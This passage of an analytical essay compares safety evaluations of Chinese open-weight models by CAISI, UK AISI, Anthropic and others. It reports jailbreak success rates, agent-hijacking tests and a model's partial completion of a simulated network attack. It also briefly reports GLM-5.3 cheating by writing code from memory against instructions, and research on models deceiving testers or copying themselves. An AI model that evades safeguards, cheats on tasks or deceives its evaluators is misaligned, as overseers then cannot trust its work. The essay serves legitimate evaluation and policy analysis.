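| GLM-5.3 | 25 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Most cyber-capable open-weight model, about four months behind |

CNAS wants the US Commerce Department to publish a security assessment covering jailbreaks and agent hijacking within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release, according to the translation in the Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng*. CAISI, which is part of the department, has usually taken three to five weeks. Only its assessment of Kimi K3 came out before the model's weights, three days ahead of them.

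**DeepSeek V4 Pro.** CAISI (2026) estimated the eight-month lag with item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability $\theta_i$ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting all the results together, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of success, so it should solve a task about 93 percent of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time. CAISI estimates the lag in months by finding when American models reached the same level. GPT-5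 reached V4 Pro's level about eight months earlier.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's results differ from DeepSeek's mostly because the two used different tests. CAISI also found V4 Pro close to the leaders or ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science. V4 Pro fell behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges), PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), none of which DeepSeek had reported. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results.

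CAISI's page on DeepSeek's V4 Pro covers capability and price. Neither that page nor DeepSeek's technical report describes how the model handles harmful requests.

**GLM-5.2.** CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest of the later evaluations and partly fills that gap, because it tested a version of V4 and Kimi K2.6 for comparison. CAISI also notes what Z.ai had reported on each subject, and states that Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for cyber capability, agent security or safeguards.

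The findings were better for Z.ai than the 2025 findings were for DeepSeek. CAISI's hijacking test puts an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, chose the one that worked best against each model, and never hijacked GLM-5.2. Automated software that kept looking for new attacks eventually succeeded, after more attempts than against other open-weight models but fewer than against the closed American models.

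GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it did not refuse any of ten agentic tasks that involved building working exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI concludes that the safeguards respond more to malicious wording than to the work itself. Security researchers might welcome this because the same work can be legitimate, but attackers can avoid refusals by leaving out their motive.

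On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. The benchmark scores whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether its answers are correct, so it doesn't measure how much they would help an attacker. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because people who host the model themselves can remove its refusals.

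**Kimi K3.** *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI. The testers put K3 in a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models.

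The network had no defenders or alarms, and its designers had built in a way through, so the testers take the result to mean that K3 can attack small, weakly defended organisations once someone gives it initial access. They estimated K3's overall cyber level from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which makes the estimate less certain than the others. K3 scored 32 percent on it and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, but CAISI's own report two weeks earlier had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent, so scores can vary between reports.

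K3's safeguards did not stop any of this. The testers published before the weights were released, so they presumably used a hosted version or had early access. If they used a hosted version, any filters Moonshot ran around the model did not stop the attempts either.

CAISI found GLM-5.3 about four months behind American systems on cyber, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer lag for the same model, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave four to seven months for the previous generation, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The groups use different tasks and date the frontier differently, so differences of two or three months between their estimates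 are unsurprising.

Z.ai never explained what it had changed during the eleven days it held the weights back. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, provides some evidence. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Anthropic's Mythos in 14 percent. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models and had kept Mythos from the public on safety grounds.

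The same article covers tests by the security firm Irregular, which also reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the most Irregular has seen from an open model. In other tests, it repeatedly wrote out code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. DeepSeek and Xiaomi found the same kind of cheating in their own training.

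### Objections to CAISI's method

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, used the announcement of the 2025 evaluation to say that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A test of three models from one company can't support such general claims. Within days, Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The editors of *Wenhua Zongheng* similarly tell readers that the CNAS report reflects American projections rather than objective facts, and that talk of security threats is a way to lobby for suppressing China.

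CAISI's choice of what to test reflects its mandate. It measures how often models repeat official Chinese narratives, and the summary describes no equivalent test for official American ones.

I would discount Lutnick's conclusions a good deal, but CAISI's measurements only a little. CAISI published several results that are awkward for the US government, including DeepSeek V4 Pro's advantage on price and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Chinese sources also support CAISI's less flattering results about Chinese models. Shanghai AI Laboratory rated the best American models well ahead on cyber offence in early 2026, and DeepSeek reports in its own paper that R1 is easy to jailbreak.

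A more technical complaint is that nobody can reproduce the results. An article on the Russian site *Takoe Kino* (May 2026) argues that two of the nine benchmarks for V4 Pro are private and that the gap is largest on those two. It gives CTF-Archive-Diamond as the example, but CAISI describes the CTF-Archive tasks as public. The private benchmarks are PortBench and ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, where V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 34 and 33 points. The gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond is larger, at 39 points, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score there from a sample of the tasks.

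Private tests require readers to trust the tester, but they have an advantage because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a data company that builds tests with CAISI, made this point to FedScoop about models that "overfit" to widely shared benchmarks.

The Decoder objects that CAISI's results show the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while the independent Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects, and V4 Pro is far behind in two of them, abstract reasoning and cyber. An index that gave more weight to mathematics and science would put V4 Pro closer to the top. Either weighting is defensible, but the lag of "eight months" depends on CAISI's.

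Critics have also called CAISI's price comparison convenient. For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded every American model that performed much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. I think the complaint is misplaced, because V4 Pro still cost less on five of seven benchmarks even though leaving out the expensive models made the comparison harder for DeepSeek. Across the seven, V4 Pro cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini.

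It is fairer to say that any single figure for cost hides the type of work. CAISI counts only tasks that both models solve, at the prices the developers list:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, from cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Processing a new document of 100,000 tokens and returning 10,000 costs about 21 cents with V4 Pro and 12 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent that keeps rereading the same files might use a million cached tokens, 50,000 new ones and 20,000 of output, which would cost 17 cents with V4 Pro and 20 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. V3.1's 35 percent cost disadvantage in 2025 is an average over many kinds of work. A company that runs the weights on its own chips pays neither developer's price.

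The most important objection for safety is that CAISI's 2026 safety tests included the makers' filters for the American models but no filters for the Chinese ones. CAISI used the American models through their makers' paid services, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers. It acknowledges that using Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service might have given different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

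CAISI says it tested GLM-5.2 without filters and Opus 4.8 with them because this matches how people would use each model. Someone who hosts GLM-5.2 gets no filters unless they add them, and users can't host Opus 4.8 themselves. The comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to download a model and to anyone worried about criminals, but it is a poor guide for someone who uses Z.ai's website. It also can't show whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully than American ones, because the American scores reflect both training and filters.

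CAISI ran its capability tests with the American models' filters switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The version of GPT-5.5 that outscored GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks therefore differed slightly from the one on sale. A criminal might get more help from GLM-5.2, which is weaker but never refuses.

### Chinese evaluators

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 47 open-weight and closed models. CAISI usually compares one new Chinese model with American ones, while Concordia tracks a large group over time and reports on misuse separately from loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia reported that misuse safeguards had improved. CAISI's results also show an improvement from R1-0528 in 2025 to GLM-5.2 in 2026, but these models come from different developers, and GLM-5.3 did badly in Anthropic's tests.

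CAISI's published assessments cover hacking, biology, hijacking and narratives. They don't measure loss of control, where Concordia saw no such progress. Chinese evaluators, above all Shanghai AI Laboratory, have done more to test whether models deceive their testers or copy themselves to another machine. No model crossed a red line in the laboratory's first round in 2025, but several crossed a key risk threshold in Concordia's August update. Concordia and the laboratory each use their own tests, which may explain part of the change.

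CAICT, which collects companies' reports on the domestic safety pledge, tested 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu in 2025. It can compare its results with those reports. Coding is a sensible place to start because it is the area where ordinary help is hardest to separate from help with cyberattacks.

Chinese evaluators also have to keep working alongside the companies they test, which may make them more lenient. CAISI has the opposite incentive, because poor results for Chinese models are welcome in Washington. Findings on which both sides agree, such as the American lead in cyber offence, deserve more confidence than findings from either side alone.

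### R1 in DeepSeek's tests and in CAISI's

DeepSeek's Nature supplement reports an average score of 95.0 out of 100 for R1 on six public safety benchmarks, slightly above GPT-4o and o1. Thirteen days after that paper came out, CAISI reported that R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of malicious requests. These results can both be true, and most of the gap between them also appears in DeepSeek's own figures.

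The table starts with results for DeepSeek's hosted service, and the test conditions then change step by step until they resemble CAISI's. DeepSeek counted unsafe answers, while CAISI counted malicious requests the model responded to. The Western models in DeepSeek's rows are GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Test | DeepSeek's filters | R1, percent | Western models, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
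| DeepSeek's own questions | On | 8.5 | 9.0 to 22.0 |
| The same questions | Off | 25.2 | 9.0 to 22.0 |
| The same questions with jailbreaks | Off | 85.9 | 12.1 to 30.4 |
| CAISI's malicious requests with a jailbreak (R1-0528) | Off | 94 | 8 |

The fourth row assumes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights without filters in 2025, as it did in 2026.

The difference in model version explains very little of the gap between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. DeepSeek tested the original R1 from January 2025, and CAISI's figure is for the update that followed, R1-0528. NIST calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original should have done no better, and using it would probably have widened the gap.

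Most of the safety gap between R1 and its rivals appears only when testers both turn off the filters and use jailbreaks. Jailbreaks got unsafe answers from R1 only 4.3 percent of the time when the filters were on, and without filters R1 was not far from GPT-4o on ordinary questions. Testing either change alone would therefore suggest that R1 is roughly as safe as its rivals.

CAISI's prompts were probably harsher than DeepSeek's too. DeepSeek's questions include many on discrimination and on ethics at work or in the family, where R1 without filters did better than on crime, while CAISI used only openly malicious requests. DeepSeek also reported an average over all its jailbreak templates. In its 2026 tests, CAISI used the jailbreak that worked best on each model, which gives a higher attack success rate than an average would. I don't know whether CAISI selected jailbreaks this way in 2025,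 when NIST mentions only "a common jailbreaking technique", but a common technique is likely to be one that works.

Different rules for borderline answers could account for all of the remaining eight-point gap between DeepSeek's 85.9 percent and CAISI's 94 percent. DeepSeek's figure excludes the 12.2 percent of jailbroken questions that R1 answered safely, for instance with suitable warnings. Counting every reply that was not a refusal as a failure would raise DeepSeek's figure to 98.1 percent, which is above CAISI's.

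CAISI also tested newer Western models than DeepSeek did. The 8 percent it measured for them is lower than any unsafe rate DeepSeek found under jailbreaks, the lowest of which was o1's 12.1 percent. Part of the difference is progress between model generations. Refusals may also contribute, since o1 refused about four in five of DeepSeek's jailbroken questions. Refusing that often keeps the unsafe rate low, and would do so in CAISI's test too.

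DeepSeek and CAISI both found that a jailbroken R1 run from downloaded weights does what it is asked nearly every time, and that Western models mostly don't. There is less evidence about DeepSeek's hosted service. CAISI did not use it in its 2026 tests, so the 4.3 percent figure relies on DeepSeek's own measurement.

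## Why the developers publish what they do

The developers could have run many of the tests that outsiders ran on their models, and published the results first. People who follow the companies give six explanations for why this seldom happens. Several may be true at once, and some fit one company better than another.

Most of the evidence is second-hand. Two of the main accounts come from people who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution deliberately doesn't name anyone he met or any organization. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues also leave their company contacts unnamed in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of essays for the Asia Society. The fullest statement from a named company is Z.ai's reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey.

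### A duty owed to the regulator

Alvin Wang Graylin writes that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not a research priority. His contacts told him that developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. On this view, companies spend only as much on safety as the rules require. Because the rules are mostly about content, companies do little work on frontier risks. The results go to the regulator, so the public sees little of them.

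Z.ai's survey answers fit this. The company listed one technical safety team, its Safety Center, with "10+" full-time technical staff, and described its work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers. The survey asked companies to separate this work from longer-term research, and Z.ai did not list any longer-term research.

The models' behaviour also fits the regulator's list, which includes national unity but not hacking. In 2025 China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that the sample test questions in the Chinese rules treat as undermining national unity. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named no programmes and wrote instead about the government's work for ethnic cultures, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended a few. A year later GLM-5.3 refused none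 of the offensive hacking tasks that the security firm Irregular gave it.

State-linked testing gives companies little reason to look further. CAICT, the think tank that collects companies' reports on the domestic pledge, began a safety benchmark in April 2024 that covered subjects such as a model's "appeal for power". Its update for early 2025 reported only hallucinations (invented facts), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Later that year, CAICT tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, as Concordia AI reported, but CAICT published this finding, not the developers.

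Compliance can't explain everything the companies have done. No published rule required DeepSeek to publish jailbreak results that made R1 look bad, or Moonshot to take hacking material out of Kimi's training. Senior leaders at one large technology company also insisted to Labenz that they care about chemical, biological and nuclear risks. This is weak evidence, since he doesn't name the company and the leaders were talking to a foreign visitor.

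Changes in the rules can help test whether compliance drives safety work. A draft cybercrime law from January 2026 would require AI companies to monitor for the bulk generation of malicious code and report it, and AI Safety in China reports that measures issued in April require companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects. If companies do safety work to comply with rules, few should have cyber monitoring before such a law takes effect, and all should have it soon after. Z.ai and Moonshot both acted on cyber risk in 2026, and as far as Labenz knew in July, the law was still a draft.

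### Setting standards as the state's job

Labenz offers a different reason why the Chinese signatories at Seoul were so late with their frameworks. He suspects that people at these companies see safety standards as the government's responsibility. They talk to regulators every week and sometimes every day, and the government already has a framework. A company that published its own might look disrespectful. Labenz calls this a guess but says it fits everything he heard.

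The companies do put their safety ideas into state documents. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), the Cyberspace Administration guided the drafting of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, and the framework's acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped write the standard behind the filing. The panel that graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute criticised the same deference. Its disagreement with Labenz is mostly about whether the arrangement is legitimate.

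His guess has two problems. CAICT, one of the think tanks closest to the state, had presented the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as references, so a company could hardly have overstepped by following them. Z.ai also co-wrote a public framework in November 2026. That framework doesn't bind Z.ai, which could mean that the company was avoiding the role of standard-setter, or equally that it was avoiding a promise.

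While the state asks for nothing, companies that defer to it and companies that only comply with its rules should both stay silent. If officials invite them to publish, the deferential companies should do so readily, while the others should wait until refusing carries a penalty. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that Beijing require every frontier developer to publish a safety framework and test for dangerous capabilities. It points out that the Chinese government's own framework already names help with weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves, which are close to the dangers in Anthropic's policy.

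CAICT has already made a mild version of the polite request. It asked the signatories of the domestic pledge to report on what they were doing, and the public result was a list of generic practices. This is slight evidence for the compliance explanation, and it would be stronger if the companies, and not CAICT, had decided what to publish.

### Scarce chips

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Several of Graylin's unnamed contacts argued that this makes AI less safe, because labs short of chips test their models less thoroughly. They told him that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more computing power.

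Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese companies therefore still train their leading models largely on Nvidia hardware they access through partners abroad, and their engineers spend time adapting models to domestic chips.

But ordinary safety tests need very little computing. If DeepSeek's V4 Pro answered 10,000 questions at 2,000 tokens each, the answers would total 20 million tokens and cost about $70 at DeepSeek's prices. Agent tests cost more. If each hacking attempt cost $17, a hundred times as much as the office-style agent session priced in the previous section, a thousand attempts would cost $17,000. DeepSeek's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

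Some tests do take a lot of computing power, such as retraining a model to comply with harmful requests and measuring what it can do. But a shortage of computing power doesn't always prevent them. Moonshot ran out of capacity in July, yet it still trained a second version of K3.1 Pro to measure the effect of its safety measures.

A company short of chips would be expected to drop the safety tests that need a lot of compute and keep those that need little. DeepSeek published the less demanding tests for R1, but its V4 report has no section even for those. Chip controls also don't limit xAI or Mistral, and both got failing grades on safety. Graylin's contacts have an obvious interest in blaming the controls, because Chinese companies want them lifted.

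The argument is stronger if developers are short of staff rather than chips. Engineers who spend months adapting a model to Huawei chips can't spend them on safety, and Z.ai has perhaps a dozen technical staff in its safety team. More hardware would ease that shortage only if it saved engineers' time. Huawei planned the full version of its new 8,192-chip system for the end of 2026. If chips are the bottleneck, companies that get such systems should start publishing more on safety within a few releases.

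### Leaders went first

Labenz heard another line of reasoning around the start-ups. A Chinese company that reaches a capability level some months after OpenAI or Anthropic may assume that any disaster at that level would already have happened. American users have had time to jailbreak the earlier model and nothing terrible followed, so the company sees little to gain from testing for the same dangers again. Labenz compares this to Meta's thinking when it released the weights of its Llama models about a year behind the frontier, and he thinks events have so far proved Meta right.

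The reasoning holds only if the leader's and the follower's models are equally exposed, but downloaded weights are more exposed than a hosted service. OpenAI draws this distinction. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had not fine-tuned GPT-5.5 for dangerous tasks as a safety test because it does not release that model's weights. For gpt-oss, whose weights it did release, it trained the model on biology and cyber tasks to estimate the worst case and published a paper on the results. Although gpt-oss was weaker than GPT-5 in CAISI's tests, OpenAI did not treat GPT-5's record as enough.

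Developers also lack public experience with models at the highest levels of hacking skill. GLM-5.3 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at producing working attacks, but Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, so Z.ai could not learn from a year of ordinary use.

If companies reason this way, they should take more care as they catch up, whatever the law requires. Z.ai and Moonshot took more care in 2026, but DeepSeek gave no public sign of doing so.

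### Free-riding

Companies can free-ride on published safety methods, using them without helping to pay for their development. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, argues that safety research is "essentially a public good" because it tends to have high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to everyone, so companies probably do too little of it. Neither Labenz nor Graylin reports a company reasoning this way, so the case that companies free-ride rests on theory and on their behavior.

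Suppose a filter against jailbreaks costs $10 million to develop, and $1 million to adapt once somebody has published it. One large company with many users would gain $15 million from having one, and five small companies would gain $4 million each.

| Choice | Gain ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Net ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company develops the filter | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| Small company develops the filter | 4 | 10 | −6 |
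| Small company adapts the published filter | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Small company goes without | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The large company develops the filter even if no other company helps to pay, and each small company does best by waiting. A second method might have the same costs but be worth only $8 million to the large company and still $4 million to each small one. If the large company built it and the others adapted it, the six would gain $28 million in total and spend $15 million, for a net gain of $13 million. But no company builds it, because the large company would lose $2 million by doing so and a small company would lose $6 million. The example also assumes that the large company publishes what it builds, which it might not do if the filter gave it a competitive advantage.

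Chinese developers draw heavily on foreign safety work. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 relied on Stanford's results and used an OpenAI model as a grader, and the Qwen team trained on a public Western set of harmful requests. One large technology company told Labenz that it runs an AI agent that reads the American debate on AI safety and writes a daily report. State-linked bodies also use foreign work. CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety cites a jailbreak study by researchers in Germany and an international security project's list of ten common weaknesses in language models. Tencent's research institute has also used that list.

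They also share safety work of their own, which a pure free-rider would not do. Alibaba released the weights of its Qwen3Guard filters, DeepSeek published the instructions for its reviewing model, and Ant Group worked with Tsinghua University on the security framework for OpenClaw agents described in AI Safety in China. Open weights are also useful to safety researchers. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring frontier labs to release small versions of their models, calls such releases public goods because outsiders can study them. It estimates that a small version would cost under $100,000, about 0.1 percent of the budget for training the original. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish both large and small models without such a requirement.

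Chinese labs share most of their advances in making models more efficient, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, but these are different from safety methods. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that compete for a prize while adding to a danger they all face. In the model, the race would slow if every lab published its capability findings at once, because research would advance all the labs together, so none could pull ahead by doing more of it, and each would take the whole danger into account. Publishing safety findings or enforcing a minimum share of safety work would have other effects. The slowdown does not carry over to present conditions, because the leading American companies keep their findings private, and the paper notes that private research gives labs a reason to speed up again.

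The safety work that companies give away is mostly on content and securing agents. The companies need both for their own products, so they are in the position of the large company in the example. Publicly funded universities and state laboratories do most of the Chinese work on deception and loss of control. This is roughly the division the theory predicts.

Free-riding is a poor explanation for missing test results, though. DeepSeek can use a benchmark from Stanford, but it has to run the test itself, because other developers' results don't show how V4 behaves. Running the test is cheap. DeepSeek may instead be reluctant to publish because bad results would embarrass it, while the benefit of publishing goes to the people who download the model. If this is the reason, companies should start publishing when customers insist on seeing results before they buy.

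Leading companies face the same temptation to abandon restraint. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger levels. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do, so that no company has to bear the disadvantages of caution alone.

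### Work that stays private

The companies may also test more than they publish. For DeepSeek, the main evidence is the single anonymous source who spoke of unpublished tests. When asked whether it had a plan to keep human-level AI controllable, Z.ai said on the record that it had one internally, but had not published it because the field is developing rapidly and many uncertainties remain. Anthropic also chose the answer "internally", but linked to a document.

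Although Z.ai had published no framework, it also said in the same survey that it had an emergency plan with a named commander and a duty roster. It reported that it had tested its ability to withdraw a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours, held a live emergency drill in the past year, and kept round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. The institute cannot verify any of this, and withdrawing a model does not remove copies of its weights that people have already downloaded.

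Bodies close to the state can also test companies in private. CAICT invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company might well regard such testing as enough outside scrutiny.

The dates in DeepSeek's R1 evaluation suggest otherwise. The Stanford results in its safety report date from three months after the model's release. DeepSeek must have tested content earlier for its filing, but at least some of the public comparison came after the release. Z.ai is also unlikely to have a large hidden programme on frontier risks, because its team of ten or more is busy with product safety.

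The timing of publication could show whether a company had unpublished results or had not done the work. When a journal, a customer or a new law demands results, a company that already has them can publish within days, with tests dated before the release, while one that has to start the work will need months and its tests will be dated later.

### Nationality, size and position

Comparing Chinese developers with Western companies helps test all six explanations, because Western companies work under different rules and are not limited by chip controls. The table groups the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index in three ways and compares the groups' average scores out of 4.3.

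| Grouping | First group | Average | Second group | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, taken as the frontier | 2.32 | The other six | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| Nationality | The five American companies | 1.78 | The three Chinese companies and Mistral | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| Size | Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, which belong to large, older internet groups | 1.40 | The other six | 1.21 | 0.19 |

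The gap in scores is widest between frontier companies and followers, and there is hardly any gap by company size. Because all three frontier companies are American, a sample of nine companies cannot fully separate position from nationality. But among the six followers, Meta and xAI score only slightly higher on average than the Chinese companies, and Mistral comes last. The results in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition were similar.

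The public record does not support Labenz's impression that China's big technology companies take safety more seriously than its start-ups. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have almost identical scores, and the two Chinese companies that gave safety as a reason for changing a release, Z.ai and Moonshot, are both start-ups. IBM and Samsung, both far larger than Zhipu, also missed the Seoul deadline. Labenz suggests that the big Chinese companies have more to lose with the government, can afford the work, or have had longer to develop good habits. They may do more in private, and Labenz's contacts could have seen work that the index could not measure.

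Nationality is a better predictor of one narrower outcome, whether a company has published a safety framework. By June 2026, all five American companies in the index had published one, and none of the other four had. The law is probably part of the reason. The institute notes that the five published or updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and it cites laws in California, New York and Illinois. American companies may therefore also treat safety partly as a compliance duty, but under laws that require public documents. Mistral, the European Union's leading developer, doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had no framework even though the EU regulates AI safety more than most jurisdictions do.

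A framework is also limited evidence of the work behind it. xAI had published a framework, but the institute's panel found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. A follower can still have a framework. Meta reasoned about Llama much as Chinese start-ups are said to reason about their own models, yet it had a policy and tested its models.

Mistral is probably the closest Western match for DeepSeek and Z.ai, as a younger company that has released model weights and trails the leaders. It signed the Seoul commitments, as Z.ai did under its earlier name, Zhipu, and its leaders have often played down frontier risks, according to the institute. If Mistral publishes no more on safety than DeepSeek and Z.ai do, a cause specific to China isn't needed to explain why the two Chinese companies publish so little.

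Disclosure is also falling across the industry. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how openly developers describe their models, dropped from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index Report. A Chinese company that looks abroad for a disclosure norm will therefore find a weaker one than it would have a few years ago.

Following one company over time avoids some of the problems of comparing nine, because its nationality stays the same. Zhipu missed its Seoul deadline when it was well behind the leaders. Within months of reaching the top three on a major benchmark in 2026, it had published hacking scores, held back a model's weights and helped to write a framework. Moonshot began to limit its models' hacking ability once it had the highest-ranked Chinese model. By then, both companies were also under more scrutiny from foreign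 testers and from the Chinese government, which was considering export controls, so getting close to the frontier may have changed their behavior partly by bringing that pressure. DeepSeek had come just as close to the frontier in hacking ability and was under the same scrutiny, but it announced no such precautions.
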